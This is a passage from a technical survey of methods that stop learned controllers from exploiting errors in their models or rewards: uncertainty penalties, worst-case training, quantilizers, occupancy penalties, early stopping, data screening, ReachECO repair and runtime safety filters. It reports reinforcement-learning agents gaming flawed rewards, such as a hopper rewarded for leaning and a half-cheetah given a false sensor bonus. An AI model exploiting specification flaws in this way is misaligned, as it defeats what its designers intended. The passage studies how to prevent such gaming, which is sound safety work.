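Engineers can use searches and proofs to examine a controller after training. They can also change the training itself, so that the controller gains less from an error in the model or is less likely to find one. They can penalise uncertain predictions, train for bad cases, limit how far the controller departs from known behaviour, or correct it after each failure. All four usually reduce performance or require more computing, and none covers every omission.

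### Penalising uncertain predictions

The simplest change is to replace the reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Engineers often estimate $u$ with an ensemble, which Schoellig and colleagues give as an example of how model-based reinforcement learning can measure uncertainty. They train several models on the same logs from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the logs contain plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere.

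Two methods from 2020 applied this idea to learning from fixed logs. MOPO subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the largest uncertainty that any model in the ensemble predicts. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty as soon as the models disagree by more than a threshold.

The value-error identity shows when such a penalty works. Suppose $\lambda u(s,a)$ is always at least as large as the model's discounted error in that one step. The penalised score of every policy is then at or below its true value, so a policy can't look better than it is. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised score and $\pi^*$ the highest true value, then

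$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-2\lambda\sum_{s,a}\hat d_{\pi^*}(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat d_{\pi^*}$ is the visit frequency of the best policy inside the model. The penalty costs little if the best policy stays where the models agree, and a lot if it operates in a region that the logs hardly cover.

All of this depends on $u$ being large wherever the error is large, which fails when all the models leave out the same effect. The earlier plant has a true value of $10x-0.1x^4$, where $x$ is how hard the controller drives it. Here $x$ can go up to 5, but the logs stop at $x=1$. One ensemble consists of straight lines, whose disagreement grows as $0.05x$. Another includes curves with a fourth-power term, and its disagreement grows as $0.05x^4$. Both ensembles predict $10x$ on average, and the models within each disagree by 0.05 at $x=1$.

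| $\lambda$ | Straight lines: chosen $x$ | True value | With curves: chosen $x$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −12.5 | 5 | −12.5 |
| 1 | 5 | −12.5 | 3.7 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 5 | −12.5 | 1.7 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 5 | −12.5 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.5 |

A wide range of penalties gives a good result with the curves, but with the straight lines the computer either drives the plant as hard as it can or shuts it down, because no line can represent the missing term. Schoellig and colleagues note the same weakness in Bayesian linear regression, which fits weights to a fixed list of functions and calculates how uncertain the weights are. The method is overconfident if the list lacks the right function.

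An ensemble is therefore more useful if its models differ in structure as well as in their random starting points. Engineers can also penalise unfamiliar states directly, as they did with a denoising autoencoder in the chemical reactor case. Such a penalty works even when all the models agree on a wrong prediction, but it also discourages good operation that is unfamiliar. And it can't detect an omission that looks familiar, such as warmer cooling water than usual when no sensor measures the water's temperature.

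### Training for bad cases

Instead of penalising uncertainty, an engineer can list several models the plant might follow and train for the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;V_P(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of models and $V_P(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $P$ is right. Domain randomisation is a milder version that draws the simulator's parameters at random for each run and maximises the average value. Suppose the engineer suspects a gel effect that multiplies the reaction rate at high concentration by 1, 1.5 or 3. The values in this table are invented.

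| Policy | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Concentrated | 12 | 10 | −100 | −26 | −100 |

A computer picks the concentrated policy if it uses only the model with factor 1, the moderate policy if it maximises the average, and the dilute policy if it maximises the worst case. If the true factor is 1, training for the worst case gives up half the achievable value. The average also depends on how often the engineer draws each factor. If factor 3 came up in only one run in a hundred and the other factors split the remaining runs equally, the concentrated policy would have the highest average, at 9.9.

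Rare events within a single model need a different remedy, because an average gives them little weight. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent. If the cost is 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, the mean cost is 1. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes contains all the costly ones, which make up a tenth of it, so its average is 100. For a fraction $\alpha$ and a cost $C$, the general formula is

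$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big(z+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-z,0)\big]\Big)$$

In the example, the minimum is at $z=0$, which gives $1/0.01=100$. Training on this measure needs many simulated runs, because only about one in a hundred counts toward it.

The conditional value at risk is also the highest average cost that can result from multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by up to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, it gives bad outcomes up to a hundred times their normal weight. But if the model has no gel effect, a gel-effect runaway has probability zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a hundred. The runaway therefore doesn't affect the mean, the worst-1% average or the worst case. Adding more models or parameters doesn't change this unless at least one of them includes the effect. These methods suit effects that engineers know about but can't measure precisely.

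### Sampling from the better part of known behaviour

Engineers can also limit how strongly the controller optimises, which requires no knowledge of what the model leaves out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer to do this, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution $D$ over actions, such as the distribution of actions a human operator would take. It ranks the actions by score and samples from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under $D$. With $q=1$ it imitates the operator, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the operator might take.

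A quantilizer chooses any action $a$ with probability at most $D(a)/q$, where $D(a)$ is the action's probability under the reference policy. The probability of any resulting event therefore also rises by at most a factor of $1/q$. With $q=0.01$, an event of probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference policy has probability at most $10^{-4}$, even if nobody has thought of it and it raises the score. The total expected harm that the score omits is likewise at most 100 times its value under the reference policy.

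In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate policies, one policy scores highest but is worth −100. If $D$ gives each candidate the same probability, the results are as follows.

| $q$ | Chance of choosing the bad policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −1.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −100 |

A moderate $q$ does much better than either extreme, but the best value depends on how much harm the specification omits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this dependence explicit. Suppose the specification leaves out only harm, and that under the reference policy this harm costs at most $k$ on average. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

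$$\mathbb E_{Q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

where $U$ is the score and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. In the example, $k$ is 0.111 and the bound equals the true value in every row. Taylor proved that, among strategies that choose only actions the reference policy might take, no other gives a better guarantee for this kind of omission.

The guarantee fails if the specification leaves out not only harm but also benefits of unlimited size. Large benefits and losses might cancel out under the reference policy, and a quantilizer could then select only the actions that cause the losses. Carey shows that in this case only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the harm any action can do is limited but the omitted benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between has a weaker one.

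Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. For example, the hopper's training reward measured how far it leaned forward, while its true score measured distance and time upright. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning, which exploited the flawed rewards. But only the hopper quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat imitation, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory guaranteed good results only for pinball. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded runs, so they only approximated the ideal distribution.

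For a controller that acts many times, the engineer has to apply the selection to whole runs or policies. If a controller samples from the top half of the reference actions at each of 20 steps, each step can double an action's probability, so a particular sequence can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. MIRI reports that standard quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps, under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

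### Penalising changes in actions or in visit frequencies

A more common way to keep a policy near a reference is to subtract a penalty that grows as the two diverge. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in the probabilities of actions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. As described earlier, this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for changing both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference.

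They propose comparing visit frequencies, because a small change in actions can greatly change where the system goes. Suppose a reactor controller makes 100 decisions, and one of them determines whether the tank spends the rest of the run at high concentration. The reference policy chooses high concentration with probability 0.001 and the new policy with probability 0.999. If the policies otherwise act alike, the KL divergence between their actions averages only about 0.07 per decision, although the tank now operates in a different region. A policy that constantly switches between two equivalent valve settings could have a much larger action penalty without changing the tank's behaviour.

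For the measure of difference, they recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the visit frequencies of the new policy and the reference policy (the old controller), each scaled to sum to 1. If the old controller spends a millionth of its time in the gel-effect region and the new one spends a tenth, that region adds about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 1.2 to the KL divergence.

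Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They assume that the specified and true rewards have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\tilde g$ and $g$ be the new policy's gains over the reference in specified and true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. The specified reward splits into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the reference. Changing the visit frequencies can gain at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the remainder, so

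$$g\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r=0.9$, $\chi^2=1$ and $\tilde g=0.8$, the true reward rises by at least 0.4 standard deviations. With $\chi^2=10{,}000$, the specified reward would have to rise by 44 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

The correlation is hard to estimate when the omitted harm is very rare. Suppose the specified reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the true reward is the same except for an independent loss of 1,000 that occurs once in a million steps on average. The correlation is then 0.71. But a log of 100,000 steps has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such loss. The measured correlation would then be perfect, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

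Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the difference in visit frequencies during training with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They compared the penalties in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control, in language-model training and in a small grid world. In every setting, penalising differences in visit frequencies gave better true performance than penalising differences in actions. In some, they struggled to find an action penalty that prevented exploitation and still allowed a useful improvement. The chi-squared divergence was also less sensitive than the KL divergence to the weight of the penalty.

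These experiments concern flawed rewards. When the plant model is also wrong, an engineer who calculates visit frequencies in the model may underestimate how far the real plant will depart from the reference. The penalty still discourages the high-concentration policy if the model predicts the concentration correctly, even if the model omits the gel effect.

### Stopping early

Designers can also stop training before the controller learns to exploit the errors. The difficulty is choosing when to stop, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for this. If $\eta$ is the vector of a policy's visit frequencies and $R$ is the vector of rewards, the policy's expected reward is $\eta\cdot R$. The rule assumes that the angle between the specified and true reward vectors is at most $\theta$, counting only the directions in which visit frequencies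 can change.

Each round of training moves $\eta$ in some direction. If that direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the specified reward, it may be at an angle of up to $\varphi+\theta$ to the true one. The true reward can fall only if this total exceeds 90 degrees, which means that $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. Training should therefore stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in specified reward}}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

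With $\theta=30°$, training stops when the gain for a given change in visit frequencies falls below half its theoretical maximum. With $\theta=10°$, it continues until the gain falls below 17 per cent of that maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested flawed rewards on small artificial tasks such as grid mazes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the tests without the stopping rule, and never fell with it. But the rule stops training when any reward within the angle $\theta$ might begin to fall, and for most of those rewards further training would have helped. Stopping early lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the task, and less when $\theta$ was small.

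They also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case reward within the angle, without following a particular training path:

$$\eta\cdot R-\tan(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert\eta_\perp\rVert$$

where $\eta_\perp$ is the part of $\eta$ perpendicular to the specified reward. This is a form of training for bad cases that covers every reward within the angle, including ones nobody has written down.

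Neither method protects against an angle larger than the engineer assumed, and the angle is hard to estimate when the omission is unknown. The theory also assumes that the engineer can calculate the real visit frequencies. An error in the plant model changes those frequencies, and its effect on the score varies between policies, so no single angle describes it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the loss of performance as a reason not to rely on weaker optimisation for general AI systems, since weaker optimisation restricts their planning even where the objective is correct. Karwowski and colleagues' figures support that concern. A plant's owner may still accept the loss, because producing 10 per cent less polymer is much better than an explosion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes training that ignores consequences beyond a short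 horizon, which removes the incentive for long, elaborate strategies. This could be dangerous for a reactor, because a controller trained to consider only the next five minutes has no incentive to prevent a runaway that takes ten minutes to develop.

### Screening the training data

Staying near a reference can also prevent legitimate improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead checks each new piece of experience before the controller learns from it. The method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a value function on recorded transitions that contain no exploitation. When a new transition brings a reward that the reward model did not predict, MCVL trains two copies of the controller, one with the transition and one without it. It then uses the current reward model and value function to estimate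 how well each copy would do, and discards the transition if including it gives the lower estimate.

If those estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true values, MCVL rejects any transition that would make the trained copy worse by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could accumulate over many accepted transitions. Each check also requires training two copies and simulating both.

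Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In one task, a simulated sensor failure gave the half-cheetah robot a false bonus for running fast with its front end low. On all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as a controller trained on the true reward, while controllers trained the ordinary way exploited the flaws. The robot tasks needed only records of random movements to start. The grid worlds needed a version of the task without the flaw, which an engineer can build only after finding the flaw. Most of the tests also used the true dynamics to compare the two copies. If a reactor model left out the gel effect, both copies would overestimate the value of running at high concentration, so MCVL is better suited to handling false rewards than missing physics.

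### Retraining after a failure

When a search or a verifier finds a failure, the obvious response is to add it to the training data and retrain the controller. In one common version, a verifier identifies the states in which the controller acts unsafely, a program supplies a safe action for each, and the engineer retrains the controller on these corrections and on examples of its existing good behaviour. The verifier then checks the retrained controller, and the cycle repeats.

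Retraining adjusts parameters that affect the controller's actions in every situation, so correcting one failure may create another, and nothing guarantees that this cycle will end. Changing only the last action before a failure often doesn't prevent it. A car closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 8 metres, every available action leads to a crash, so the controller has to act differently before the gap gets that small.

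*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that finds the earlier action and changes only that. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The paper's examples are neural networks that a program can convert exactly into digital circuits. The name comes from the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit.

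ReachECO repeats these steps:

1. It calculates, one step at a time, a set of boxes that contains every state the modelled system could reach.
2. If the controller's action in some box could lead to an unsafe state, it searches for another action that keeps the system safe.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for an earlier change that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
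4. It uses a constraint solver to choose one action for each cell that satisfies all the repairs together, preferring actions close to the original ones.
5. It resumes the calculation from the earliest step that the repairs affect.

It records states from which no available action can prevent a later failure, so that it can avoid them without repeating the search.

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO. If it returns a controller, the modelled system is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the reachable set has stopped growing. It ends with either a controller or the answer "unknown" if there are finitely many cells and actions and the solver finds a solution whenever one exists. If it tries every action, it finds a safe controller whenever some controller with the same cells would pass the same safety check. Trying every action is usually too slow, so in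 the experiments it tried a limited selection.

The main test used five trained controllers for adaptive cruise control. The starting states covered about 96 per cent of the states from which a car approaching another can still avoid a collision. Some methods received the exact boundary of these recoverable states in advance.

| Method | Boundary given? | Time | Behaviour changed | Proved safe? |
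|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Retraining, same type of controller | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining, conventional neural network | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
| ReachECO | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the safety requirement | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

The comparison is imperfect because the methods did not all start from the same kind of controller. Another patching method changed only 1.2 per cent of a conventional network's behaviour, but the available verifier could not check the patched network. The average reward of the controllers ReachECO repaired rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so improving safety did not reduce performance on this task.

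In a docking task, ReachECO certified all three controllers, changing 0, 5 and 3,309 cells, in each case less than 0.001% of the total. In a task where a car steers around obstacles, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability calculation found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The simulated runs hardly ever visited some of these cells, so the repair may have removed rare failures that the tests missed. It may also have removed apparent failures that arose only because the boxes are larger than the true reachable set.

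All the tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge. The proofs also don't account for anything the model of the plant omits. ReachECO may make a controller more sensitive to such omissions, because it looks for the latest change that still works in the model. If the repaired car starts to brake at exactly 10 metres but its real brakes are 10 per cent weaker than modelled, it will hit the car ahead at about 3 metres per second. An engineer who suspects this can include weaker brakes in the reachability calculation.

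### Can engineers exhaust a long tail one failure at a time?

Some AI-safety researchers argue that fixing failures as they appear can't make a system safe when most of the risk comes from a very large number of rare cases. A system with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion possible groups of six, so if failures arise from interactions among six subsystems, engineers could fix thousands of them without noticeably reducing the total. The researchers compare this to a fire insurer that prevents each kind of fire after it happens. Within a few years, the insurer nearly eliminates the fires that used to happen about once a year, and within a few decades, those that used to happen about once a decade. But the rarest fires, which are enormous, still happen, and there are fewer small fires to serve as warnings.

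Their opponents reply that a large number of possible failures doesn't make those failures likely. Many known failures of self-driving cars have had a single simple cause, such as misclassifying a person pushing a bicycle. They also point out that large software companies release products with many bugs, fix them as users find them, and still create enormous value. The other side answers that this works because most software bugs don't kill anyone. Where a single error can be ruinous, even careful testing may not be enough. In 2012, a faulty software deployment ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in about 45 minutes. The fault lay partly in how engineers had installed the software, which the tests did not cover.

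Which side is right depends largely on how many causes the failures have. Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 hours on average. The first has 100 causes of failure, each producing a failure once in 100,000 hours. The second has 100,000 causes, each producing a failure once in 100 million hours. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each cause the first time it produces a failure.

| Hours of testing | Failure rate with 100 causes | Failure rate with 100,000 causes |
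|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 hours | 1 in 1,001 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 22 million hours | 1 in 1,010 hours |

After a million hours, the engineers have fixed nearly every cause in the first system and about 1 per cent of the causes in the second. They can tell the systems apart by how often new kinds of failure appear. If the rate hardly falls after hundreds of repairs, continuing in the same way won't help.

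The example assumes that no repair creates a new failure, which makes it too optimistic for a learned controller. Retraining changes which states the controller visits, so the controller may start to exploit another error in the model. But a single change can also remove many causes of failure. A mechanical limit on the polymer concentration, for example, prevents every failure that needs a concentrated mixture, whatever combination of feed, weather and valve faults would have set it off. The sceptics are therefore right about patching individual cases in a complicated, open environment, but in a reactor or another bounded plant, engineers can often trace many failures to one physical cause and remove it.

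### Choosing a method

The methods address different omissions, so engineers may need to combine several of them.

| Method | Omissions it addresses | Omissions it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on disagreement among models | Errors in regions where the models disagree | An effect that all the models lack |
| Penalty on unfamiliar states | Errors in states unlike those in the logs | Changes that the sensors don't register |
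| Worst case over models, or varied simulator parameters | A known effect of uncertain size | An effect outside the chosen range |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | A rare event that the model includes | An event with probability zero in the model |
| Quantilizer | Any harm that is rare under the reference policy | Harm that is already common under the reference policy |
| Penalty on visit frequencies | Errors in states that the reference policy seldom visits | Harm too rare to show up when estimating the correlation |
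| Early stopping | A reward that is wrong by no more than a known angle | Larger reward errors, and errors in the plant model |
| Screening of training data | False rewards that are absent from the initial data | False rewards already in that data, and missing physics |
| Retraining on failures | Causes that testing has revealed | Causes that have not yet produced a failure |
| ReachECO | Unsafe behaviour that the plant model can reproduce | Effects outside the plant model |

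## Limiting the controller while it runs

A controller may propose a dangerous action in service, no matter how carefully engineers train and test it. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so engineers can use one with a neural network too complicated to verify. But the filter makes its predictions with a model of the plant, which, like the controller's specification, is incomplete.

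### A trusted controller in reserve

The simplest arrangement, the simplex architecture, pairs the learned controller with a plainer one that engineers trust. The learned controller runs the plant until it outputs an action that would take the plant out of a safe set of states, and then the trusted one takes over. The trusted controller is usually less efficient, but engineers can analyse it.

An accident can become unavoidable before it happens, as with the earlier car that had 8 metres left but needed 10. The safe set therefore has to exclude some states that break no rule, so that the switch happens while the trusted controller can still prevent the accident.

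Engineers can compute the safe set in advance or have the filter simulate the trusted controller at every step. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. ("Run time assurance" is another name for safety filtering.) The filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to five seconds of the trusted controller, which pushes the pendulum back in proportion to its angle. If any simulated state exceeds the limit, the trusted controller takes over.

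### Shields, barrier functions and predictive filters

A logical shield checks each action against a formula that engineers have proved safe in advance. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point $e$. At position $x$ and speed $v$, it may accelerate only if

$$x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e$$

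where $A$ is the acceleration, $B$ the braking rate and $T$ the longest time until the next decision. The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for that time, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. If the condition fails, the shield makes the train brake. Suppose a car uses the same rule at 20 metres per second, with $A=2$, $B=8$ and $T=0.1$. It may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 27.5 metres away. Checking this takes almost no time, because the engineers did the difficult part when they proved the rule.

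A control barrier function restricts the controller more gradually. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, much like the barrier certificates used in proofs but with the sign reversed. The filter permits only actions for which

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$. In each instant $h$ can then shrink only in proportion to its current value, so it never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ and never reaches zero. On the boundary itself, $h$ may not shrink at all.

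For a car at distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is $h=d-v^2/(2B)$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If $a$ is the car's acceleration, then $\dot h=-v-va/B$, and the condition becomes

$$a\le B\Big(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\Big)$$

The table shows the result for a speed of 20 metres per second, with $B=8$ and $\gamma=1$ per second.

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | What the filter permits |
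|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 m | Acceleration up to 4 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | Holding the speed or braking |
| 35 m | 10 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The filter then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

A predictive filter needs only a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. At each step it searches for a short sequence of actions that starts close to the controller's proposed action and ends in that set. It carries out the first action, then searches again. If a later search fails, it can fall back on the rest of the previous sequence. To allow for disturbances, the filter predicts a range of possible states at each future step. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) note in *Safety Filtering While Training* that predictive filters usually need less preparation than other kinds but more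 computing during operation. Their simulated drone makes 50 decisions a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each search.

### The filter's own specification tail

All three filters for the car depend on the braking rate. A filter designed for braking at 8 metres per second squared lets a car travelling at 20 metres per second come within $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ metres of an obstacle. If the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is wet, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and if it starts braking at 25 metres it will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

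A driver who always keeps 60 metres away will never discover the error. But a controller rewarded for speed will often operate close to the 25-metre limit, because keeping a greater distance takes more time. Suppose a cautious driver comes closer than 50 metres for one minute in a thousand, and the learned controller does so half the time. If they drive on the same road and their brakes are weak equally often, the controller will be closer than 50 metres with weak brakes 500 times as often as the driver.

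Training with the filter can make this worse. Without the filter, a controller that drove too close in simulation would sometimes crash, lose reward and learn to keep its distance. If the simulator and the filter both assume strong brakes, the filter prevents every simulated crash, so the controller has no reason to stay back from the limit.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests on a real drone show how a filter can leave rare cases uncovered. They measured how far the drone's movements differed from the model's predictions, so that the filter could allow for the difference. The largest error was 0.1267, but because there were many outliers, they set the allowance at the mean error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. The largest error was about two and a half times that allowance. This may be a sensible compromise for a small drone in a laboratory, but the filter's guarantee doesn't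 cover the largest errors, which are the most likely to make it fail.

### Training with a filter

If engineers add a filter only after training, the controller may repeatedly output an action that the filter blocks, which makes the plant oscillate. Control engineers call this chattering. Training the controller with the filter in place lets it adapt to the filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which keeps the plant within the largest set of states where safety can be maintained and changes only actions that would take it outside that set. The best policy trained and run with this filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe, because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and training can still find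 the best one.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated a fallback controller that brought the car to a stop, and it prevented every violation. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. They recommend using the most permissive filter available. That is sound advice if the filter's model is right, but a filter that permits everything that is safe according to its model leaves no margin for what the model omits.

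*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two robots. In its example, four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with a filter won more simulated games than those trained by eight other methods. The theorem requires perfect filters and covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe actions. In both papers, the filter used in training has to stay on afterward.

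Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, using three simulated tasks, two learning algorithms, four kinds of filter and five training arrangements, with ten random starting points for each combination. They then ran each trained controller 100 times, with and without a filter. The table gives average success rates for one algorithm, PPO, with a filter that simulated the trusted controller.

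| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

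Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter. This dependence varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and it was more common with PPO than with the other algorithm. In the docking tasks, the filter enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. A controller trained under that limit could rely on the filter to slow the spacecraft, which would explain why some failed without it. The controllers that did best without a filter had usually been trained without one and penalised for breaking the safety rules. If training itself has to be safe, the researchers recommend using a filter and penalising the controller whenever the filter intervenes.

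Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later ran a similar comparison using a predictive filter and a different task, in which a simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight for a maximum score of 250. In training, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction the filter made.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
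| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controllers were nearly useless without the filter. With a penalty weight of 10, their average score was the same with or without the filter, although it varied much more without it. Even these controllers broke the safety limits once the filter was off, so a controller that can still do its task without a filter isn't necessarily safe without one.

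The controller's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter works, but it means engineers can't count the two as separate protections. Suppose the filter is down for one hour in 10,000, independently of what the controller does. If the controller proposes a dangerous action in only one hour in 1,000, a dangerous action will go unblocked in one hour in ten million. If the controller has learned to rely on the filter and proposes a dangerous action every hour, that rises to one hour in 10,000.

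### Filters that revise their assumptions

A filter that always assumes the weakest possible braking keeps the car farther back than necessary on a dry road. Feng and colleagues therefore design shields whose assumptions become less cautious as data arrive. In one version of their train example, the actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield relies only on the braking that the current bounds on these constants guarantee.

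Suppose the car's brakes are rated at 8 metres per second squared, $\varphi$ is zero, and at first the engineers know only that $\theta$ is at least 0.5. The guaranteed braking rate is 4, and the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements then show that $\theta$ is at least 0.9, the guaranteed rate rises to 7.2 and the distance falls to 28 metres. The engineers prove the shield safe once, for all values of the bounds, so it needs no new proof while it runs. The measurements are noisy, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

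The constants must also stay the same while the controller runs. If the filter establishes that $\theta$ is at least 0.9 on a dry road and it then rains, the bound is wrong. Feng and colleagues partly address this in another version, where the slope of the track varies with position but only at a limited rate. The shield relies less on a measurement as the train moves away from where it was taken. The same approach might work for grip that changes gradually, but not for a sudden patch of ice.

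Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, make fewer assumptions about the form of the error. During flight, they train a neural network to predict the difference between a drone's measured motion and a simple model of it, and add that prediction to the barrier condition. In simulation, earlier adaptive filters, which treat the error as a fixed combination of known effects, did not keep up with disturbances that changed over time. In a physical test, a 38-gram drone flew in circles past an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind. It stayed further from the obstacle after its first encounter with the wind, so the filter was still using the wrong model during that encounter. That is acceptable for a tiny drone but not for a reactor, where the first encounter with the gel effect could be a runaway reaction.

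*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) examines when a controller can learn enough before taking a risky action. The paper defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if the more dangerous of two possible models were true. The controller needs evidence to justify this action before taking it, because the action's own result arrives too late.

In his main example, a device is either healthy or worn. A command $u$ earns a reward of $u$ but, in a worn device, uses up $\theta u^2$ of a limited thermal reserve $d_0$. After each command, the controller receives a noisy measurement of $\theta u$, where $\theta$ is zero for a healthy device. Larger commands reveal more about the device's condition, but they also use up the reserve faster if it is worn. The total evidence available before commitment is therefore at most

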